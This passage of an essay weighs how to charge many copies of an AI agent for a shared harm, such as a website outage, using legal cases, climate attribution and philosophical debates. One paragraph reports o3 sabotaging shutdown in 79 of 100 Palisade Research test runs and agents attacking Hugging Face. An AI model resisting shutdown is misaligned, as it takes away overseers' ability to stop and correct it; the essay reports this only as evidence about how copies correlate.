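On another view, the answer depends on the intentions of the people involved. *Overdetermination and Obligation* argues against Parfit that an act's wrongness does not depend directly on what the group's acts bring about. It holds that the agents' intentions separate wrongful acts from permissible ones in these cases and also affect who is liable to punishment or compensation. Parfit had already moved some way in this direction. In another of his cases, one man poisons the victim and a second kills him painlessly before the poison works. In the 1984 text, Parfit explains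 that the second man acts wrongly because he is a member of a group who together do harm. The later printing changes "a member" to "intentionally a member".

The intention view would charge a copy that someone has told to flood the website, and not a copy that is looking up opening hours, even if they send identical requests. But in the website example none of the 1,000 copies intends an outage, so a charge based on intention would be $0 for all of them.

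### How courts decide who is a cause

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which a defendant caused the harm only if it would not have happened without what they did. The test works for most accidents, but it fails when causes are redundant. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, each person who started a fire can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway. Under this test, both escape liability and the owner gets nothing. All 1,000 copies could make the same defence, though none could if exactly 400 had acted, because the harm would then have required every one of them.

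The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whom Parfit quotes in his notes, wrote that in such cases the test "must break down altogether" unless lawyers also ask which conditions were sufficient. Richard Wright, an American law professor, developed their idea in the 1980s into the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually occurred and were together enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without it.

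Any one copy and 399 others that also sent requests form a group of 400, which is enough to bring down the website. Without that copy, the group would have only 399 members and the site would stay up. Under the test, the copy is therefore a cause, and the same reasoning applies to all 1,000.

The NESS test determines whether an agent was a cause, but not how responsible it was. Later theorists have graded responsibility by how many others would have had to act differently before a given agent's action made a difference. The test also counts many innocent parties as causes. For example, a human visitor who loaded one page as the site was failing could belong to a sufficient set. This causes little trouble in a negligence case, because a court also asks whether the person was careless, and an ordinary visitor was not.

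### Market shares: Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories

In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), the Supreme Court of California had to decide who should pay for an injury when nobody could tell which company had caused it. Judith Sindell blamed her malignant tumour on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug, and Sindell could not show which of them had made her mother's pills, so her case would have failed under the ordinary rules.

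The court allowed her suit to proceed by four votes to three. If she sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES, each would owe a part of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills that harmed her. The majority argued that a careless manufacturer should bear the cost rather than an innocent patient. It also expected each company's total payments over many cases to roughly match the harm it had caused. A company that had sold a fifth of the drug would have caused about a fifth of the injuries, so paying a fifth of the damages in every case would cost it about as much as paying in full for its own victims.

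Justice Frank Richardson, writing for the dissenters, objected that a company might have to pay even though it very probably had no part in the plaintiff's injury. He thought only the legislature should make such a change. In Brown v. Superior Court (1988), the same court held that each company owes only its own share, so a plaintiff who cannot sue them all recovers less than her full loss.

Charging by market share solves one problem with the leave-one-out charge, under which the operator of 700 copies paid for the whole outage and the operator of 300 paid nothing. By market share, they pay $700 and $300. An operator gains nothing by splitting its fleet among ten companies, because the ten bills add up to the original bill.

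But the California majority's justification doesn't apply to the website outage. Each patient's pills came from particular manufacturers, and the court used market shares to estimate the harm each company had actually done. If harm grows in proportion to the number of copies, an operator's share of the copies is also a good estimate of the harm it did. When harm occurs only past a threshold, there is no individual harm to estimate, because no operator caused a separate $300 or $700 of the outage.

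### Relative roles: Paroline v. United States

In Paroline v. United States (2014), the United States Supreme Court considered a harm that thousands of people had caused together. Doyle Paroline had pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, two of which showed a victim the courts called Amy. She asked him to pay for all her lost income and future treatment, about $3.4 million, although thousands of others had viewed the images. A federal statute required offenders to pay the "full amount" of a victim's losses, and the court took this to cover only losses the offence had caused.

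Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, accepted that the but-for test could not be met, because nobody could show that Amy would have lost less if this one man had never seen the images. But the majority thought it would be perverse to turn away a victim of many wrongdoers because no one of them had caused her losses. It also refused to make one possessor pay for what thousands had done. It said a judge should instead order an amount that fits the offender's relative role in causing the losses and is neither severe nor nominal.

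The majority declined to give a formula and listed factors for judges to consider. The factors include how many offenders courts have already convicted, how many more they are likely to convict, and how many offenders there are in total. They also include how many images the defendant had, whether he passed them on, and whether he had any part in making them.

Four justices dissented. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, would have awarded Amy nothing. Roberts argued that the statute required proof of the losses Paroline himself had caused and that no such proof was possible, so Congress would have to change the law. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have made each offender liable for the whole loss and let the victim collect from any of them until she had been paid in full.

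The three opinions would charge one of the 1,000 copies different amounts. If all the copies played equal roles, the majority's approach gives about $1. The Chief Justice's gives $0. Justice Sotomayor's makes the copy liable for $1,000, though the volunteers could collect only $1,000 in total. Her approach suits victims best when most of the wrongdoers are out of reach. It works badly as a penalty inside an agent's objective, because a copy that expects to be charged the full $1,000 would give up an errand worth $900 even if 999 others were going to take the site down anyway.

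Congress responded in 2018 with a law that kept the relative-role standard but set a minimum of $3,000 for each offender. The law also ends the offenders' liability once the victim has recovered her full losses. Without that limit, the minimum payments could have added up to more than the harm. In the website example, if each of 1,000 copies had to pay at least $5 towards a $1,000 outage, together they would pay at least $5,000.

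In both cases the courts relaxed the rules of causation for defendants they already treated as wrongdoers. Paroline had committed a crime, and the California court assumed for its ruling that the drug companies had been careless. A copy that looks up opening hours has neither committed a crime nor been careless. If the volunteers had published a limit on automated requests and the copies had ignored it, each copy would have done something wrong regardless of the outage, and charging it a share would be much closer to what the courts did.

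## Measuring how total harm grows with the number of copies

Calculating an equal share requires only the total harm and the number of copies. The leave-one-out and add-one-in charges also depend on how much harm fewer copies would have caused, so a designer has to estimate the damage curve before calculating them. Each of the four curves below starts at $0 with no copies and reaches $1,000 with 1,000 copies, but they differ almost everywhere in between.

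| Damage curve | D(n) in dollars | 100 copies | 500 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | n | $100 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Threshold | 1,000 if n is 400 or more, otherwise 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Convex | n²/1,000 | $10 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Saturating | 1,000·ln(1+n)/ln(1,001) | $668 | $900 | $1,000 |

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Harm to a website is proportional if every request uses the same amount of the volunteers' bandwidth, and convex if each extra request also slows down the others. The saturating curve could fit copies that all want the same page, because the server can store the page after the first request and then serve it with little work.

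### Charges that add up to more or less than the harm

A curve is convex if each further copy adds at least as much harm as the one before it, and concave if each adds at most as much. The saturating curve is concave, and the proportional curve counts as both. When D(0) = 0, two lines are enough to compare the leave-one-out charges with the total:

D(n) = [D(1) − D(0)] + [D(2) − D(1)] + … + [D(n) − D(n−1)]

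Let D(n) be the total harm from n copies, with D(0) = 0. If D is convex, the last copy adds at least as much harm as any earlier one, so D(n) ≤ n·[D(n) − D(n−1)]. If D is concave, the last copy adds no more harm than any earlier one, and the inequality reverses.

The first line holds because all the terms between D(0) and D(n) cancel. The last bracket is the leave-one-out charge. Summed over all n copies, it is at least the total harm if the curve is convex and at most the total harm if it is concave. The first bracket is the add-one-in charge. By the same argument, its sum over the copies is at most the total harm if the curve is convex and at least the total harm if it is concave.

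The threshold curve is neither convex nor concave, because every bracket except the 400th is zero. Its leave-one-out charges can therefore add up to more than the total harm, as they did earlier with 400 copies, or to less, as they did with 1,000.

| Curve, with 1,000 copies acting | Leave-one-out, per copy | Sum | Add-one-in, per copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $1 | $1,000 | $1 | $1,000 |
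| Threshold | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Convex | $1.999 | $1,999 | $0.001 | $1 |
| Saturating | about $0.145 | about $145 | about $100.33 | about $100,330 |

On the convex curve, 999 copies do $998.001 of harm, so the last copy adds $1.999. On the saturating curve, the first copy does about a tenth of all the harm and the last copy does almost none. The charges add up to $1,000 only on the proportional curve, where the leave-one-out, add-one-in and average charges are all the same.

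### Why a charge can be right without adding up

On the convex curve, the leave-one-out charge collects $1,999 for $1,000 of harm. That is too much as compensation, but it gives each copy the right incentive, because the volunteers save $1.999 when one copy stays away. A copy whose errand is worth $1.50 should therefore stay away, but the average charge of $1 would let it go ahead.

The difference matters more when copies can choose whether to join. Suppose each errand is worth $0.60 and copies keep joining as long as the errand is worth at least the charge. Under the leave-one-out charge, copies stop joining after the 300th, which adds $0.599 of harm. Those 300 errands are worth $180 and do $90 of harm, for a net gain of $90, the largest possible with any number of copies. Under the average charge of n/1,000 dollars, copies stop joining only after the 600th. Those 600 errands are worth $360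 and do $360 of harm, so the net gain is zero. Economists use the same reasoning when they recommend taxing pollution at its marginal damage, the harm done by one more unit.

But the marginal charge has to change with the number of copies. If the designer fixed it at $1.999, the figure for 1,000 copies, every copy would stay away and the possible gain of $90 would be lost.

A correct price for one more copy also does not show that the whole activity is worthwhile. On the saturating curve with 1,000 copies acting, each copy goes ahead because its errand is worth $0.60 and the charge is only $0.145. Each decision is right given what the others do, yet together the copies produce $600 of benefit and $1,000 of harm. This cannot happen on a convex curve, because each earlier copy adds no more harm than the last one, so if the last copy is worth its harm, the earlier ones are too. On a concave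 or threshold curve, the designer also needs to compare the total benefit with the total harm.

### Counting requests and measuring harm

A designer could estimate the curve directly by running 50, 100, 200 and more copies against a duplicate of the website and recording the total harm each time. The leave-one-out charge is much harder to measure than the average charge because it is a small difference between two large totals. If each measurement of total harm could be off by $50, the average charge for 1,000 copies would still be between $0.95 and $1.05. But the difference between the measured harm of 1,000 copies and that of 999 could be off by $100, when the true difference is a dollar or two.

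Comparing 1,000 copies with 800 reduces this error to at most $0.50 per copy but introduces another, because the harm curve may bend between those two points. On the convex curve, the comparison gives $1.80 per copy instead of $1.999. Fitting a curve to many measurements helps with both errors if the fitted curve has the right shape.

Operators of public websites usually have only their traffic records as evidence. The best-documented cases involve crawlers, programs that download pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, reports figures from 51Degrees, a company that sells software for identifying visitors' devices. The company found that visits from AI bots that harvest content had risen by more than 60% in 12 months. Estimating harm from these visit counts takes more information.

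The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, estimated in April 2025 that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic (quoted by jsr6720 in *Robots all the way down*). If both percentages cover the same traffic, a bot's page view produced, on average, about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

The Wikimedia Foundation's slides *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* explain the difference. The foundation serves about 25 billion page views a month and keeps copies of popular pages in regional caching centres. Human readers mostly request those pages, while crawlers visit any address, including obscure pages that only the main data centres can supply. On the volunteers' website, the harm from 1,000 copies checking the same opening hours may therefore follow a saturating curve, while the harm from 1,000 copies reading different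 old pages may follow a proportional or convex one. The designer can't determine the curve from n alone, because it also depends on which pages the copies request.

The count can also be wrong. *اتجاهات جديدة في استخدام ويكيبيديا* (2026), a Wikimedia Foundation post in Arabic, describes a surge of apparently human traffic around May 2025, most of it from Brazil. After improving its detection methods and reclassifying the data for March to August, the foundation concluded that much of the May and June surge came from bots built to avoid detection. The corrected figures showed human page views about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024.

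A similar mistake would distort every charge for the website outage. If 500 of the 1,000 copies were mistaken for human visitors, the average charge would be $2 for each detected copy and nothing for the others. An estimated curve would also be too steep, because it would attribute the whole $1,000 to half the requests.

Records of small numbers of bots are often missing as well. Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, found that most of the online collections he studied did not recognise bot traffic until it affected their service. He also found that bots tend to arrive in bursts and that the collections' analytics were not designed to count them. A curve fitted to such data would be based mainly on days when something went wrong, so the designer would have little evidence about whether smaller numbers of bots had been harmless.

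### What goes wrong near a capacity limit

A website can respond quickly until shortly before it fails. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, requests arrive at random and one server answers them in turn. If the server can answer 400 requests a second and each of n copies sends one request a second, the average response time is 1/(400 − n) seconds. That is 5 milliseconds with 200 copies, 50 milliseconds with 380 and a full second with 399. At 400 copies, the queue grows without limit.

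A straight line through the readings for 0 and 200 copies would predict a wait of about 7.5 milliseconds for 399 copies, less than a hundredth of the true figure. Small errors in estimating the server's limit matter too. If the server could answer only 390 requests a second, the wait with 380 copies would be 100 milliseconds instead of 50.

The limit for bots also changes with the number of human visitors. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reprinted a Wikimedia Foundation post reporting that demand for images and videos had grown steadily since early 2024, largely because of programs collecting images for AI models. The foundation had built its systems to handle sudden surges of human interest, but the higher everyday load left less room for those surges.

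After former US president Jimmy Carter died, for example, many people watched a video of his debate with Ronald Reagan. heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* reports that pages then loaded slowly for some users for about an hour, and that the Wikimedia Foundation blamed the scrapers. But if the delays required both the scrapers and the surge of viewers, removing either group would have prevented them. Each group's leave-one-out charge would then be the whole delay, and the two charges would add up to twice the harm.

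For the same reason, the volunteers' website might fail at 400 copies on a quiet day and at 250 when a local newspaper links to it. Data pooled over many days would show harm rising gradually between the lowest and highest limits, even if on each day it jumped from nothing to $1,000. Because the pooled curve averages over days, a designer who knows how many people are visiting today can estimate today's limit more accurately.

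Operators also change the curve by defending themselves. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026), the foundation was blocking or slowing about 25% of all automated requests by March 2026, up to billions a day. It also began limiting how many requests programs could send through its application programming interfaces (APIs), which software uses to request data. Tweed (2026), in *New global API rate limits*, told developers that automated requests were still causing "unsustainable load". Measurements from before and after these limits belong to different curves. Crawlers may now slow the site down less, but some of the harm has moved to the engineers who write and maintain the filters, and a curve that counts only outages would omit it.

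InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a case close to the website example. The Wikimedia Foundation investigated agents that it links to OpenAI and found that they had sent millions of API requests, crawled millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of queries to the search service of Wikidata, its database of facts. It suspects that this traffic was one factor in a partial outage of the search service in May.

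The leave-one-out charge for "one factor" in an outage could be the cost of the whole outage or $0. To determine which, an investigator would need to know the total load at the time, how much of it came from the agents, and the load at which the service fails.

### Removing one fossil-fuel producer or adding it alone

Climate scientists have estimated damage curves for a much larger group of contributors. Two papers published in *Nature* in 2025 traced harm from extreme heat to individual fossil-fuel producers, counting emissions from both producing and burning the fuel. The curve was almost straight in one paper and bent sharply in the other.

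Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated the income the world lost to extreme heat between 1991 and 2020. They ran a simple climate model with all historical emissions and again without one company's, and took the difference in global temperature as that company's contribution. They converted this difference into a change in the temperature of the five hottest days of the year in each region, then used a statistical relationship from past data to estimate the resulting loss in economic growth. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible assumptions to obtain a range.

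Callahan and Mankin's leave-one-out losses for the five largest emitters were $2.05 trillion for Saudi Aramco, $2.00 trillion for Gazprom, $1.98 trillion for Chevron, $1.91 trillion for ExxonMobil and $1.45 trillion for BP. These sum to $9.39 trillion. When they removed all five companies together, the loss was $9 trillion. The gap of about 4% could be entirely due to rounding of the joint figure.

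Losses rise almost in proportion to emissions over the range tested. Each percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850 added about $834 billion to the losses. Callahan and Mankin drew the curve by removing emissions from the actual total, so it does not show how much damage one company would have caused if it had been the only emitter.

Other choices, such as the start date, changed the results far more than the curve's bend did. A contributor of 5% of emissions was responsible for $4.2 trillion if the count began in 1850, $3.3 trillion if it began in 1977, when ExxonMobil made its first successful warming forecast, and $2.5 trillion if it began in 1990. The range for Saudi Aramco alone was $0.85 trillion to $3.64 trillion.

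Callahan and Mankin also held the oil trade and other economic conditions constant. They did not specify whether the missing company had never produced its fuel or had cleaned up its emissions. If it had never produced the fuel, a competitor might have sold some in its place, just as another copy might take over a task that one copy abandoned, and the company's true effect would be smaller than estimated.

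Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, studied 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 and 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement. For each heatwave they estimated how its temperature and its probability had changed. In their statistical model, a heatwave's temperature rises in proportion to global warming, so removing a producer's warming and adding it alone give the same answer. The probability does not rise in proportion, and there they calculated both. Let P(G) be the probability of a heatwave at least as hot as the actual one when global warming is G, let g be one producer's part of the warming, and let M be the part due to all 180 producers:

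leave-one-out: P(G) − P(G − g)

add-one-in: P(G − M + g) − P(G − M)

They expected a copy's real contribution to lie between the two charges, so they averaged them. Whether this works depends on the curve. In the website example with 1,000 copies, averaging the leave-one-out and add-one-in charges gives exactly $1 per copy on the convex curve, because each copy adds more harm than the one before by a fixed amount. On the saturating curve, the average is about $50.24 per copy, or more than $50,000 in all. On the threshold curve, both charges are $0, so the average is too.

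The probability of a rare heatwave can rise by more with each added producer. Suppose ten equal producers together raise it from 0.1% to 1%, an increase of 0.9 percentage points, and each multiplies it by the same factor. Their leave-one-out contributions sum to about 2.06 points, their add-one-in contributions to about 0.26, and the averages of the two to about 1.16. Averaging removes most of the error in this case but still overstates the increase by more than a quarter.

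Quilcaille and colleagues compared the sum of the contributions with the total probability under all three methods and found that the average came closest. They plotted the gaps between the methods but gave no numbers for them. Even the averaged contributions did not add up to the total for a 2022 heatwave in Cyprus, so they dropped that event from the analysis. Dropping it was a reasonable way to protect the other results, but a designer charging AI copies cannot leave out an outage when the charges fail to add up to the total harm.

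The choice between measuring temperature and measuring probability made a much larger difference. Carbon Brief's *Study links world's top oil and gas firms to 200 more intense* reports that Saudi Aramco's emissions made the heatwaves 0.04°C hotter on average but made 51 of them at least 10,000 times more likely. Emissions from Elgaugol, the smallest producer in the study, made 16 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely.

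A multiple can be that large when the starting probability is tiny. If a heatwave's probability was one in a billion before industrialisation and is one in a hundred now, a producer that accounts for a thousandth of today's probability has added one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original probability. According to Scientific American, the uncertainty about individual producers is often high, largely because the most extreme heatwaves are rare.

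The calculation by Quilcaille and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that a single producer's emissions would have been enough to make these heatwaves possible, because neither comparison puts a producer alone in the preindustrial climate. The leave-one-out comparison keeps everyone else's warming. Even the add-one-in comparison keeps the warming from sources other than the 180 producers, which was about 0.63°C in 2023, almost half of the 1.30°C total. For the website, the equivalent would be to test one copy "alone" on a server that already had hundreds of other visitors, and then compare the result with an empty server.

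## Estimating the chance that one copy tips the outcome

A designer who knows the damage curve exactly still can't say what one copy's requests will cost, because the leave-one-out charge depends on how many other copies act. A copy usually has to decide before anyone knows that number. It can still be given an expected charge, which takes the charge for each possible number k of other copies and weights it by the probability of that number:

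expected charge = Σ P(k others act) · [D(k+1) − D(k)]

On the threshold curve, only one term of this sum is not zero. If the outage needs T copies and costs L dollars, one more copy matters only when exactly T − 1 others act:

expected charge = P(exactly T − 1 others act) · L

A copy in that position is pivotal, meaning its own choice decides whether the outage happens. For the website, T is 400, L is $1,000 and there are 999 other copies, so the charge depends on the probability that exactly 399 of them send requests.

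### Four assumptions about the other 999 copies

| What the other copies do | Chance that exactly 399 act | Expected charge |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts independently with probability 0.4 | about 0.026 | about $26 |
| Each acts independently with probability 0.5 | about 4 in 100 billion | almost $0 |
| All are certain to act | 0 | $0 |
| All share one unknown probability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 | exactly 1 in 1,000 | $1 |

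If the copies act independently, each with a known probability p, the chance that exactly 399 of the other 999 act is C(999, 399) · p³⁹⁹ · (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰, where C(999, 399) is the number of ways to pick which 399 act. At p = 0.4, about 400 others act on average, and the actual number usually falls within 30 of that, so 399 is one of the most likely results. At p = 0.5, the average is about 500, and a result of 399 is as unlikely as getting exactly 399 heads in 999 fair coin tosses.

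The independent model gives a noticeable charge only if p is very close to 0.4. At p = 0.3, the chance that one copy tips the outcome is about 5 in a trillion, which is reasonable because the website almost never fails. But at 0.45, the expected charge is only $0.14 although an outage is more than 99.9% likely, so copies with errands worth $0.60 could all go ahead. The $26 charge at p = 0.4 doesn't match the harm either. About 400 copies act and would pay about $10,300 in total, but the outage happens only about half the time, so it costs about $510 on average.

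The last row of the table has a simple derivation. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each of the 999 other copies, and let a copy act if its number is below the shared probability p. Since p is itself equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, there are now 1,000 random numbers of the same kind, and p is equally likely to be the lowest, the highest or anywhere in between. Exactly 399 copies act when p is the 400th lowest, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,000. Calculus gives the same answer:

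∫₀¹ C(999, 399) · p³⁹⁹ · (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ dp = C(999, 399) · 399! · 600! / 1,000! = 1/1,000

The chance does not depend on how many copies it takes to cause the outage. The expected charge of $1 equals the average charge when all 1,000 copies act. It also equals the Shapley value, which averages a copy's effect over every order in which the copies could have joined, because a copy is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 places in the order.

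A designer rarely thinks every value of p is equally likely. The chance of being pivotal depends on how much probability the designer puts on shares close to 40%. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5, that chance is about five times higher than if p could be anywhere from 0 to 1, because the same total probability is spread over a fifth of the range. The expected charge is then about $5. If p is somewhere between 0.8 and 1, the charge is practically zero.

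### Why copies of one model resemble the shared-probability case

In the independent model, the designer already knows p, so watching 999 copies gives no new information about the thousandth. But copies of one model share weights and instructions, and before launch the designer doesn't know how these will lead them to treat the website. For example, an instruction to check official sources before answering could make every copy more likely to visit. Differences between users' errands tend to cancel out over 1,000 copies, but a mistake about the shared tendency makes the estimate for every copy wrong in the same direction.

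Copies that share weights can still act differently. In Palisade Research's shutdown tests, o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, so two runs picked at random would have gone the same way about two-thirds of the time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face agreed more closely, but they could read each other's messages, so some may have been following the others rather than deciding separately.

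Test runs can narrow the range for p. Suppose the designer starts with no idea of p, runs 100 copies in a duplicate of the website's setting, and sees 40 of them send requests. The expected charge for one of 1,000 copies is then about $8. That is less than the $26 for a known probability of 0.4, because 100 runs still leave p uncertain by about five percentage points either way. If 79 of the 100 send requests, the test runs reduce the expected charge to practically zero, even though they show that an outage is almost certain.

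One copy also has no chance of tipping the outcome if the copies always decide alike, because either none of the other 999 acts or all of them do, and never exactly 399. So correlation raises the charge only when it leaves the designer unsure how many copies will act and makes a number near the threshold reasonably likely.

The calculation also assumes that a copy learns nothing about the others from its own decision, which is false when p is shared. In the table's uniform case, the probability of an outage is about 84% if this copy acts and 36% if it holds back, a difference worth about $480. The copy's own requests cause only about $1 of that. The rest arises because a copy's decision to act is evidence that copies like it tend to act. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should take such evidence into account when it chooses. In any case, $480 could not be each copy's share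 of the bill, because charging all 1,000 copies that amount would collect $480,000, far more than the outage costs.

### Kagan's argument that the expected harm is the average

Consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results, seems unable to condemn an act that makes no difference, even when many such acts together do great harm. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan defends consequentialism by arguing that a person who doesn't know whether an act will make a difference should judge it by its expected results, which depend on the chance that the act is pivotal.

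His main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold. Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken that day, all 25 make a difference, not only the last, because the butcher would not have ordered the crate if any one of them had stayed away. If 67 people buy, nobody makes a difference, because 66 purchases would also have led to two crates. For a buyer who knows nothing about the total, there is a 1 in 25 chance that it is a multiple of 25, in which case staying away would spare 25 chickens. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore one chicken, the same as the average effect.

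Like Parfit, Kagan rejects equal shares of the harm, but his calculation gives the same figure as equal shares would. It assumes that the buyer has none of what he calls special information. If someone could prove to a buyer that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken today, the buyer would know that a 67th purchase changes nothing, and Kagan accepts that there would then be no consequentialist objection to it.

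His argument is easier to make for the crates than for the website. In *Können Konsequenzialisten mit Überdeterminiertheit umgehen?*, Mösenbacher distinguishes thresholds that recur from those that occur once. Suppose every 25th copy cost the volunteers $25, and each copy acted independently with probability 0.5. The number of other copies that acted would vary by more than 25 from one occasion to the next, so one more copy would have almost exactly a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the next $25 cost. The expected charge would be $1. With a single outage at 400 copies, the same 0.5 probability gives a charge of almost nothing. A single threshold matters only if the total is likely to come close to it, whereas the likely total hardly matters when thresholds recur.

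### Buffers

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argued that people usually do have special information. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. He would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000. Because sales have never come close to 18,001, each customer's expected effect on the number printed is essentially zero. Kagan's reasoning would instead give each customer about a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts, an expected effect of one shirt.

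The unsold T-shirts are a buffer that absorbs changes in demand before they affect production. Budolfson thinks most supply chains have buffers. Shops sell unsold meat for dog food, for example, and ranchers respond to a bad market by feeding their cattle less instead of raising fewer of them. Even a small buffer can protect production from one customer's choice if it is reliable. Budolfson argues that Kagan, Peter Singer and Alastair Norcross wrongly infer "my act has a 1 in n chance of triggering the harm" from "some number of acts between 1 and n will trigger it". The inference leaves out what people know about how far the usual total is from the next threshold.

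He also notes the odd result that if factory farms deliberately wasted more meat, each customer's effect would shrink, and buying the meat would become easier to justify, although the animals would suffer more. An operator of web agents could likewise lower each copy's expected charge by launching extra copies, for example 1,000 that are almost certain to act instead of 400.

Hedden disagrees about how much people know. In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, he argues that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them. A buffer that makes a purchase less likely to have an effect will usually make the effect larger if it happens, and only the probability multiplied by the size matters. Low profits one year can also persuade ranchers to leave the business the next, so a purchase that has no effect now might have one later. A shopper who knows that buffers exist still doesn't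 know where the new thresholds lie. Hedden thinks even experts on the chicken industry don't know, so a shopper is in roughly the position Kagan described. Norcross also argues that the objections to these calculations fail.

Hedden accepts that Budolfson is right about Richard, because the example supplies the facts that real shoppers lack. He adds that even a customer who knows none of the numbers can expect to be far from a threshold if someone has set up the supply chain to keep demand away from the thresholds. A website may work this way. If the volunteers buy enough server capacity for several times their normal traffic, one copy's chance of being pivotal on an ordinary day is close to zero.

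The disagreement is therefore partly about evidence, and a designer of AI agents has more of it than a shopper. A shopper can't count the world's chicken purchases, but the company that runs the 1,000 copies can count their requests and may have test results for the website. So Budolfson's objection is stronger when the designer calculates the expected charge from all these records than when each copy calculates it from what it can see.

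An expected charge does not have to equal the average charge to be useful, though. Hedden argues that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of 100 meals, buying a chicken is wrong even if the purchase causes, on average, only a hundredth of a chicken's suffering. Similarly, an errand worth $0.60 is not worth running if the copy's chance of causing the $1,000 outage is even slightly above 6 in 10,000.

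### Acts that only bring the harm forward

In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, the philosopher Julia Nefsky considers whether one car trip could push greenhouse gas emissions past a threshold for worse floods or storms. She reports Budolfson's argument that it almost never could, because other people's emissions would cross the same threshold a tiny fraction of a second later anyway. The philosopher John Broome has replied that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even that delay could change where a storm strikes. Nefsky answers that the delay is as likely to reduce the damage as to increase it, so the two possibilities cancel out.

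She accepts that a trip could matter in one case, where global emissions peak exactly at a threshold and then fall. Without the trip, the threshold would never have been crossed. Similarly, in the website example, removing one copy prevents the outage only if arrivals stop at exactly 400. If copies keep arriving after the 400th, removing one only delays the outage until the next arrives.

Even if the chance is large enough to count, Nefsky thinks judging acts by their expected harm and benefit leads to the wrong moral conclusions. In one example, Ms. Lavish drives her SUV for pleasure most Sundays, heats an indoor pool and flies often. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment, rarely travels and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If one of Green's trips produces the same emissions and enjoyment as one of Lavish's, the expected harm and benefit are equal. An approach that condemns Lavish's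 trip on these grounds must also condemn Green's, which Nefsky finds too strict.

This objection is serious for deciding who behaves wrongly, but less so for setting a charge. A fee on each trip would cost both drivers the same for the same emissions, and Lavish would pay far more over a year because she drives more. A copy that sends a few requests for a user who rarely needs the website should likewise face the same charge per request as one working for a heavy user.

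### Harm with no trigger point

Kagan's calculation works only if some act triggers the harm. He argues that one must, even when the harm grows by steps that seem too small to notice, as in Parfit's case of the Harmless Torturers. The victim says he isn't in pain before the first turn of the switch and says he is after the last. If no single turn changed how he felt, his answer could never change, so at least one turn must make a difference.

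As Spiekermann recounts, Nefsky replied in 2011 that Kagan had been too quick to dismiss the difficulty. Kagan's argument resembles the sorites, an ancient puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing all of them does. Spiekermann describes how the harm could rise without any noticeable step. A victim might be unable to tell any two neighbouring settings apart and still be able to tell the first from the last, much as people can fail to distinguish neighbouring shades in a long series from red to orange.

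Hedden agrees that the victim might not notice any single step, but denies that two settings must be equally painful if the victim can't tell them apart. If every setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. So some turn of the switch must add pain, whether or not the victim can identify it. According to Gunnemyr's *Making a vague difference* (2024), Nefsky found serious flaws in Kagan's argument without showing that its conclusion was false.

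The question is easier to settle for the website because the volunteers measure their loss in dollars. The increases from each copy must add up to $1,000, so at least one copy makes a difference, even if no one can find out which. The formula for the expected charge applies whether the loss rises gradually or comes from a sudden outage.

### The chance of deciding a presidential election

Elections have the same structure as the outage, with a tie in place of the threshold, and researchers have estimated the chance that one vote decides the outcome. In the United States, each state has a number of electoral votes, and nearly all states give all of theirs to the candidate who wins there. A single vote can decide the presidency only if the other votes in the voter's state are tied and the winner needs that state. A state is needed if neither candidate has reached 270 electoral votes without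 it, as pakremp explains in a later repeat of the calculation.

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, multiplied the probability that a voter's state would be needed to win the election by the probability of a tie in that state if it was needed. A state with a 1 in 10 chance of being needed and a 1 in a million chance of a tie in that case would give each voter there a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. They took the probabilities from forecasts based on state polls a week before the 2008 election. Voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had the highest chances, about 1 in 10 million each. The national average was 1 in 60 million.

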